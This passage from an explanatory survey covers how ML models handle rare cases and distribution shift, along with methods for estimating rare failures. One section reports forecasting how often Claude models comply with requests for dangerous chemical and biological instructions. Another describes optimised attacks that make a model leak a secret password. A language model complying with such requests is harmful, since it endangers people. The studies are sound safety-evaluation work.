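| Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumour slides (new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (later years, worst region) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
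| Toxic comments (worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers scored highest on all five shifted tests, including against Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining. On toxic comments, they gained 8 points in the worst group but lost 11 points on the ordinary test. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests had the same relationship as it did for ordinary classifiers, so the higher shifted accuracy went with higher accuracy overall. On CelebA and toxic comments, the generative classifiers had higher shifted accuracy than that relationship would predict, which is stronger evidence that they relied less on shortcuts.

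Training from scratch makes the comparison fair but weakens the baselines. On Waterbirds, plain training with ImageNet features reached 69.1% in Gourabathina and colleagues' trials, more than twice the 32.2% here, and several methods that start from such features beat 79.4%. Generative classifiers are also slower to use because they have to run the model at least once for every possible label, which takes little computation for two classes but a lot for a thousand.

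### Adding data

The difference between 32.2% and 69.1% suggests that *pretraining*, or first learning features from a large general collection, can help rare groups more than many specialised methods do. The two figures come from different teams with different settings, so the difference is only a rough measure of pretraining's effect. The gap is even larger for last-layer retraining without group labels, which scores 31.6% when the network is trained from scratch and 89.0% with ImageNet features. This makes sense if the method can only reweight existing features, since a network trained only on the small Waterbirds set may never have learned the birds' shape well.

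Targeted collection is the most direct remedy when developers know what is missing, and it worked when researchers added drawings to CLIP's training data. But someone has to find the cases, and each further gain tends to need many times more of them. Augmentation takes less effort because it alters existing images, for example by cropping them or changing their backgrounds, but it covers only variations that somebody thought to include.

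Synthetic cases can go further by creating members of a rare group. Delzer and Bender tested *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which works in four steps:

1. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the model's answer.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the right answer has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the model must have responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
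4. The developer retrains the last layer on the enlarged set.

If a model recognises smiles by a watermark, the generator might darken the watermark without changing the mouth. This produces a picture of an unsmiling person with a dark watermark, the combination that the training data lacked.

Delzer and Bender compared this with group DRO and last-layer retraining on very small datasets. Most had 800 training images, of which 8 came from each rare group. In the artificial "squares" images, the answer is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. The follicle images are a real medical dataset with a larger rarest group, of 93 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on large or ordinary test sets:

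| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (two rare groups) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiles with watermark (two rare groups) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (two rare groups) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour slides (two rare groups) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tumour slides (one rare group) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
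| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Synthetic cases did best on the first three datasets, but the comparison favours them. The teacher was another network rather than a person, and Delzer and Bender had trained it on data with equal numbers from every group. It had therefore learned from many more rare cases than the other methods received. Bender also helped develop the synthetic-case method. Group DRO was used to repair a finished model, although it is usually used to train one from the start.

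Last-layer retraining was at an even greater disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained on images the network had already seen, to keep the data equal for all methods. For most datasets they used 32 images in all. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. The method worked well on the follicle images, where the network classified 81.6% of the retraining set correctly at the start.

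### Choosing a method with two validation cases

Every method in that comparison has settings to choose, and the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group. A model's accuracy on such a group can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a model is right on 20% of the group's cases. It has a 4% chance of getting both validation images right, if the two are independent. Among 50 such models, the chance that at least one gets both right is

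1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

A developer who tries many settings is therefore likely to find one that looks perfect on the rare group by luck. Delzer and Bender saw this in their own results. They tested a method that removes the shortcut from the network's features, and the setting that did best on the validation images of blond hair did not do best on the test images. Even on the follicle images, they chose a version of this method that averaged 76.6% across the groups, when another setting would have averaged 81.1%.

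Larger validation sets would help, but somebody has to find the rare cases and label their groups. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the labelling with software that clusters images by the parts that most influenced the model's answer. It worked almost perfectly on the squares. On the smiles, only 6 of the 30 images it put into one rare group belonged there. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. The software sometimes grouped images by an unrelated feature, such as a black bar across some of the tumour slides.

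The methods in these trials that use no group labels must instead get their information from a teacher who knows the right answers, from pretraining on other data, or from the model's own errors. Accurate group labels do not remove the trade-off between groups. On a version of the squares with one rare group, last-layer retraining with nearly perfect labels raised that group's accuracy but lowered the others' accuracy so much that one of the common groups then had the lowest accuracy.

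## Trials of safeguards used while a model is running

Developers can add safeguards that work after training, so that the model doesn't need to have learned every rare case. A system can look up facts for the model, screen its inputs, let it decline to answer, keep adjusting it, or hand the case to a person. But most of these safeguards need some part of the system to detect that a case is unusual, and that part can also fail on rare cases.

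### Retrieval

Reasoning helps a language model produce facts it has stored, but *retrieval* can supply facts it never stored, including those that emerged after training, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The developer first splits a collection such as Wikipedia into passages. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever scores the passages and places the best few before the question, and the model reads both before answering.

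Keyword retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then pick the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A dense retriever can match "birthplace" with "born in" even though they share no words.

The gains on rare facts can be large. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 working from memory on the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects. Across all of PopQA, retrieval changed GPT-3's answers in both directions:

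| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of the newly wrong ones, so irrelevant text probably caused most of the new errors. Always choosing the better of the answers with and without retrieval would have given 51% accuracy. A rule that retrieved text only for subjects with few Wikipedia page views approximated this choice. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage for the popular subjects. This version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated all questions alike.

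Kandpal and colleagues also found that retrieval helped at every level of rarity, but most on rare facts. How often their keyword retriever found the right passage still depended slightly on how many documents mentioned the fact.

Dense retrievers have a more serious problem with rare subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question, and how often GPT-3.5 then answered correctly:

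| Retriever | Answer found, rare subjects | Answer found, common subjects | GPT-3.5 accuracy, rare subjects | GPT-3.5 accuracy, common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| BM25 (keyword) | 62.6% | 53.8% | 30.5% | 42.6% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 80.0% | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| RPDR (dense, trained on rare subjects) | 74.5% | 81.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

NV-Embed, a larger dense retriever, found the answer for 89.9% of common subjects but only 55.0% of rare ones. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever returned a page about John X of Antioch. Zhang and colleagues think dense retrievers mainly match the common word "John" because the full names appeared too rarely in training for the models to distinguish them.

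RPDR is Contriever trained further on 22,000 artificial questions about rare subjects. The team selected questions that another network could reconstruct from their vectors, expecting these to be easier to learn. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions about rare subjects raised the success rate from 52.3% to 66.8%, about two thirds of the full gain, so the selection mattered less than the extra data. The training questions came from templates similar to PopQA's, so the gain may be smaller on questions that people phrase themselves. RPDR also did poorly on unusual spellings, which keyword search handles better. Sending each question to whichever of these two retrievers suited it better raised the success rate on rare subjects to 79.1%.

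Developers can identify many of a retriever's blind spots in advance. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers on pairs of linked Wikipedia entries, such as a church and Romanesque architecture. Given one entry, the retriever had to rank the other among the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The test used related entries as queries instead of real questions, so the 11% doesn't indicate how often users' questions fail. A simple statistical model could estimate from an entry's vector alone how often a retriever would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between estimated and actual rates. Adding background text to documents that mentioned hard-to-find entries improved a standard ranking score by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

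Current search agents can search many times before answering, but more searching does not reliably help. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu (2026) compared six agents on difficult research questions and found that accuracy was more closely related to how much of the relevant evidence an agent retrieved than to how many times it searched. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), agents often retrieved the right documents but did not always open them or use them well. Neither study examined rare facts separately.

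### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class:

s(x) = max over y of P(y∣x)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that this tends to be higher for correct answers than for errors or unfamiliar inputs. The main alternative is distance from the training data, which developers measure in the features that the network computes. A common version is

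s(x) = − min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

where e(x) is the input's features, μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and Σ describes how they vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.

At any threshold, the detector rejects some familiar inputs and accepts some unfamiliar ones. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar images passed.

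When unfamiliar inputs are rare, error rates like these make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector misses 60% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones. It then rejects 40 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is correct.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better scores of this type will not solve the problem, because neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how strongly the model favours one of its labels over the others, and distance measures how unusual the input's features are. To illustrate this, the team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. The distance score rated a random dog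 as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. An ordinary ImageNet photo may show several objects, for example, so that more than one label fits.

These errors fell only slowly as models and their training data grew. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers usually helped it detect new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes.

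Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise a more practical objection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Users need a detector to catch errors, but a model can handle an unfamiliar input well or a familiar one badly. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after the images were brightened. At those rates, given 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of brightened images would block 196 errors but also discard 804 correct answers, and it would let through all 63 errors on the ordinary images.

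Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors, which flagged every unfamiliar image, for 27 sets of such images and two network designs. Even when all the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, which the network was bound to get wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. They recommend judging detectors by the network errors they catch, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a similar recommendation.

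That is a better measure of immediate harm, but an unfamiliar input can matter even when the model's answer is right. If a car's detector for European signs reads a Chinese sign correctly, the car is still outside the conditions its safety tests covered.

A system can also check for both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use a separate score for each and accept an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. Using two scores helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but added little when they were similar.

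### What a detector can learn

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that no algorithm can do this reliably in every case, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and there is no limit on how many familiar examples the algorithm can collect. However many it has, the gaps between them could contain familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

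Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. If the region of familiar inputs also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of examples is always enough. Detection is also learnable without the gap if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly enough.

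These results rule out a detector that works without any assumptions about the inputs it will meet, though a good detector for a particular problem, such as blurred scans, may still be possible. The distance rule also rejects rare but legitimate cases that are far from every training example, because it can't distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

### Abstention

A model that declines uncertain cases can be more accurate on the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases that it answers. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, which fall into three groups by confidence:

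| Confidence | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 686 |
| Medium | 200 | 160 |
| Low | 100 | 40 |

The model is 88.6% accurate when it answers every case. If it declines the low-confidence cases, it answers 90% of cases with 94% accuracy. If it also declines the medium-confidence cases, it answers 70% of cases with 98% accuracy.

Declining to answer low-confidence cases can mainly affect rare ones. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 cases are rare and 60 of those are in the low-confidence group. If the model declines to answer that group, 75% of rare cases go unanswered, but only about 4% of common ones. If the rare cases are patients with an unusual condition, most of those patients will need to be diagnosed another way.

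How often a model should decline depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses p points and declining scores 0, then answering with confidence c is worthwhile when

c − p(1 − c) > 0, which means c > p / (1 + p)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is p = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if p = 5, only when it is more than 83% sure. With no penalty, guessing never lowers the score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used language-model tests give no credit for declining to answer. One of them, a set of school mathematics problems, is also used as training material, so models can learn from it to answer whether or not they know the answer.

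*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that uses p = 1, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison.

Scores have since risen considerably. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or is only partly correct on the other 9%. An earlier version of the leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which implies 24% wrong and 9% declined or partly correct. The newer model gives half as many wrong answers, mostly because it can answer more questions correctly. When it doesn't give a fully correct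 answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized may not be enough to make it decline when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models under different penalties. DeepSeek's reasoning model acknowledged uncertainty in its reasoning but rarely declined to answer as a result. Training can have more effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

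### Adaptation during use

In *test-time adaptation*, a model keeps adjusting to the inputs it receives. These inputs have no labels, so the adjustment needs some other signal. One method updates the averages that many networks use to standardise their internal features. For a feature with value h, the network calculates

z = (h − m) / √(v + ε)

where m and v are the feature's mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a new hospital's scanner makes every image brighter, the mean from training is wrong. Recalculating m and v from the new images can remove much of the difference.

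Recalculating m needs a reasonably large and varied batch of images. The typical error in a mean from n independent images is the feature's standard deviation divided by √n, so it is a tenth of the standard deviation with 100 images and the full standard deviation with one. A single bright scan isn't enough to tell whether the scanner has changed or the patient is unusual. If the network has only one value of the feature per image and recalculates m from a single image, m equals h, and z is zero whatever the image shows.

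Another method adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy:

−Σ P(y∣x) ln P(y∣x)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, so updates that lower it raise the probability of the model's leading answer. This can help the model adapt if its leading answers are mostly right, but on rare cases they are often wrong. Suppose a wildlife model gives a night-time picture of a horse a 60% probability of being a cow. The update raises that probability, which makes the same mistake more likely on the next horse. Entropy is also zero if the model confidently gives every input the same answer, so repeated updates can make the model useless by pushing it toward doing that.

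Developers can reduce the risk by changing only a few parameters, ignoring uncertain inputs or regularly restoring the original model. These precautions also limit how much the model can adapt, and ignoring uncertain inputs excludes many rare cases. Any update also makes the model slightly different from the one the developer tested.

### Handing over to a person

A chatbot can decline to answer and leave the user to look elsewhere, but a moving car has to do something immediately. With *remote assistance*, a robotaxi sends camera images and a question to a person in an operations centre. That person might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path, while the car's software continues to drive. With a *minimal-risk stop*, the car halts where it is least likely to cause harm, ideally at the side of the road. Both usually depend on the software detecting the problem, so the car may not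 use either one when its software is confident but wrong.

Remote assistance also depends on cars not all needing help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That makes 100 requests an hour, which is enough work for three or four people, so a team of ten has spare capacity. Now suppose the traffic lights fail across the city and every car sends a request within ten minutes. That is 2,000 minutes of work, and the same team will need more than three hours to finish it.

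Cars in a fleet run the same software and share the same gaps in training, so they may all fail in the same event, as many robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco. Minimal-risk stops can also cause more harm when many cars make them at once. One stationary car is a nuisance, but hundreds can block roads needed by emergency services and by the staff sent to move the cars. If the event also disrupts mobile networks, the cars' requests for help may not get through.

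A company can simulate simultaneous requests from its whole fleet to see how long the queue would get. It can also let cars handle some situations without approval, for example by treating a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but only if someone has anticipated the situation.

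## Estimating rare failures before release

Knowing how often a model will fail helps a developer plan safeguards, but testing gives only a rough estimate when failures are rare. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer whose model passes every test can therefore be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

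If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is 0.1%, so it could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure. The limit is much higher for rare cases. If only 30 of the 3,000 tests came from a rare group, the model could still fail on about 10% of that group.

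### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with confidence C that a car's failure rate per mile is at most F, it has to cover

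n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a failure. For deaths and 95% confidence, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

| What the test drives should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
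| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The second row is so much higher than the first because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. A safer car takes longer to produce them, so its safety is harder to measure. (The third row allows a 20% chance that the test drives miss a real improvement.)

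Both the rule of three and RAND's calculation assume that test conditions match those of later use. Suppose a car never fails on dry roads but fails on 5% of trips in rain, and 10% of its trips will be in rain, so its failure rate in use is 0.5%. If the developer runs all 3,000 tests on dry roads, the car passes every one and the calculated limit is 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. Repeating similar tests can also make the limit too low. If the 3,000 tests consist of ten near-copies of each of 300 scenes, they provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the limit should be closer to 1%. Miles driven before a software update can also be weaker evidence about the current car.

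### Forecasting from near-misses

A model can pass a test narrowly. If a chatbot would comply with a harmful request in one attempt out of 50, a single attempt will usually miss the problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near-misses to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test input, measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities.
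2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p gets closer to 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one input in n will exceed: ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the straight line fits one of them.

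On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one test input in 100 produces the behaviour at least once in a million attempts, and one in 1,000 does so at least once in 10,000 attempts. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 4.1, so one input in 100,000 should produce the behaviour in at least 1.7% of attempts. The developer would get this estimate from a test set in which the model had probably never failed.

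Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on the company's Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were.

Over that wider range, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small difference in absolute risk. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

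Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular sentence. A smaller trial counted any answer containing a key word from the instructions. In that trial, forecasts of whether the most effective request would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75% of the time.

Failures can also be likely overall when no single input is very risky. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

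1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 500,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, this is over 99%.

In all these trials, the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source and differed only in number, by at most a factor of about a thousand. Real attackers change their requests after seeing which ones fail, and users find new purposes for a model. Jones and colleagues leave the effect of such shifts to later work.

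### When the test set lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed errors in these forecasts. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is of a kind the model handles much worse. A test set of 100 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, while 100,000 inputs after release will contain about 100. The forecast line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the worst scores after release lie far above it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that missing a high-risk kind of input always lowers the forecast. Other sources of error can raise or lower it, and chance variation in the highest test scores tends to raise it.

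The forecasts had the same bias on real prompts. The team took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

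If a model's risk scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula would not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, use the scores in the first to forecast the highest scores in the second, and train the model to reduce the error. This training can make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier. In one trial, the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that is meant to raise a risk score.

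They tested it first on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 contained about three. On new passwords, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training the model simply to avoid leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

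But both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, a more accurate forecast has little practical value. In the second test, where an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a better score cut it by a factor of 15. After a correction based on past forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

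A version designed to change the model as little as possible is more relevant to a developer who wants to know the risk of an existing model. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The main version ruined the models' replies in the earliest runs on the toxic prompts.

The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training also requires a large set of inputs that already includes the rare kind. The method can therefore make small test sets more informative about known kinds of failure, but it doesn't help with kinds for which nobody has collected examples.

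### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. In a driving simulator, they can vary how fast a pedestrian moves, how far ahead of the car the pedestrian steps out and how hard it rains, and concentrate on the combinations that come closest to a collision. Developers need to search even in simulation. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says that demonstrating a very low rate of severe collisions by brute force would take an infeasible number of real or simulated tests.

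A search can still yield a failure rate if the developer knows how common the chosen scenarios are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of 10,000 simulations of that event. Such collisions should then occur on about one trip in 50 million. Simulating random trips would have taken about a billion trips to produce the same 20 collisions. This is importance weighting again, and it still misses failures in scenarios that nobody simulated. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of the event. If pedestrians step out five times as often as the developer assumed, the collision rate will be five times the estimate.

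Without those frequencies, a search can find examples of failures but cannot estimate how often they occur. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt can uncover failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others outside the area searched. Deliberately causing severe failures can also be dangerous when the system acts in the real world.

Lists of scenarios are hard to complete because ordinary things can combine in rare ways. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around.

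Developers can search logs from real use for such cases, but they have to decide whether to look for rare cases or hard ones. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, looked for both in videos of people walking through 30 cities. They trained a model to plan the next five steps of a route, then searched a separate set of about 288,000 short episodes. They counted an episode as rare if its combination of objects, positions and movements was unusual, and as hard if the model's plan was among the 3% furthest from the walker's actual path, measured either over the whole plan or at its end.

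Only 24% of the hard episodes were rare, and only 14% of the rare episodes were hard. A developer who searched only for unusual scenes would have missed three quarters of the hard ones and spent most of the effort on scenes the model already handled. (The paper defines the rare set as the top 5% of episodes, but the two percentages imply about 8%, so the exact overlap is uncertain.)

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training, and argues that every mistake a self-driving vehicle makes when its equipment is working involves one. The navigation results suggest that this is hard to use as a guide when searching for failures, since most of the hard episodes looked common. The results do not refute Koopman's claim, because the measure of rarity was coarse and could have missed ways in which an episode was unusual. Some hard episodes may also not be failures, because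 the walker's path is only one reasonable route, and software reconstructed it from the video.

Hard cases were useful for further training, provided that the model also saw ordinary ones:

| Further training on | Average error, all episodes | Average error, hard episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random episodes | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard episodes | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random episodes | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

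Xia and colleagues chose the hard test episodes based on the original model's errors, so almost any change to the model might have slightly improved its performance on them. The small gain from random episodes suggests this effect was minor.

When developers know which groups of people or conditions matter, they can test each one separately. For a group that makes up 0.1% of users, 300 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the group's failure rate is below about 1%. Recruiting members directly avoids sampling about 300,000 users at random to find those 300. Each such estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, so testing more groups makes at least one error more likely. To be 95% confident that 20 groups all have failure rates below about 1%, a developer needs about 600 tests without a failure in each. Methods such as OODSelect can suggest further groups to test.

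### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer who has many inputs from the new setting but no right answers for them can still estimate a model's accuracy there in several ways. One method uses a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary labelled cases, the developer picks the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 75% of the new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method measures how often different models agree. A third compares the mix of answers the model gives on the new cases with the mix of right answers in the ordinary data, and predicts lower accuracy the more they differ.

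Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods for predicting accuracy on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they ranked the models by predicted and by actual accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Shifted test set | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Mix of answers | Effective methods |
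|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial noise, blur and similar changes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 5 of 10 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 of 10 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 of 10 |

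Most methods worked on artificial changes, which earlier research had used most often. They did worst on the last three test sets, where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes this. Suppose one model relies on gender to predict hair colour. It is 95% confident that blond men are not blond, but is right about only 25% of them. A second model relies on gender less and is 70% confident and 60% accurate, so ranking the two by confidence puts the less accurate model first.

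The extreme failures in the "mix of answers" column occur because each of the last three test sets contains a single group, in which every case has the same right answer. A perfect model would answer "waterbird" for every waterbird on land, but only about 23% of the ordinary images show waterbirds, so the method would rate that model as very inaccurate. It would rank models in the wrong order even if none of them used a shortcut.

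Yu and colleagues checked this for some of the other methods. They tested one kind of object at a time in a collection of pictures in four artistic styles, so there was again only one right answer but no strong shortcut. Five methods that don't depend on a mix of labels then had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. This is indirect evidence that shortcuts caused those methods' failures, because the pictures and models also differed. A cleaner test would vary the strength of the shortcut in the same images.

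Even a high correlation may not be enough before a release, because it shows only that a method can pick the better of several models. A developer with one finished model needs to know whether its accuracy will be 95% or 70%.

### Safety cases and standards

Developers of self-driving vehicles can combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Two standards address hazards that such an argument might overlook.

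The first is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. In ISO's terms, the camera's limitation is a *functional insufficiency* and the low sun is its *triggering condition*. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers set a criterion for acceptable risk, evaluate the known scenarios, and estimate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones.

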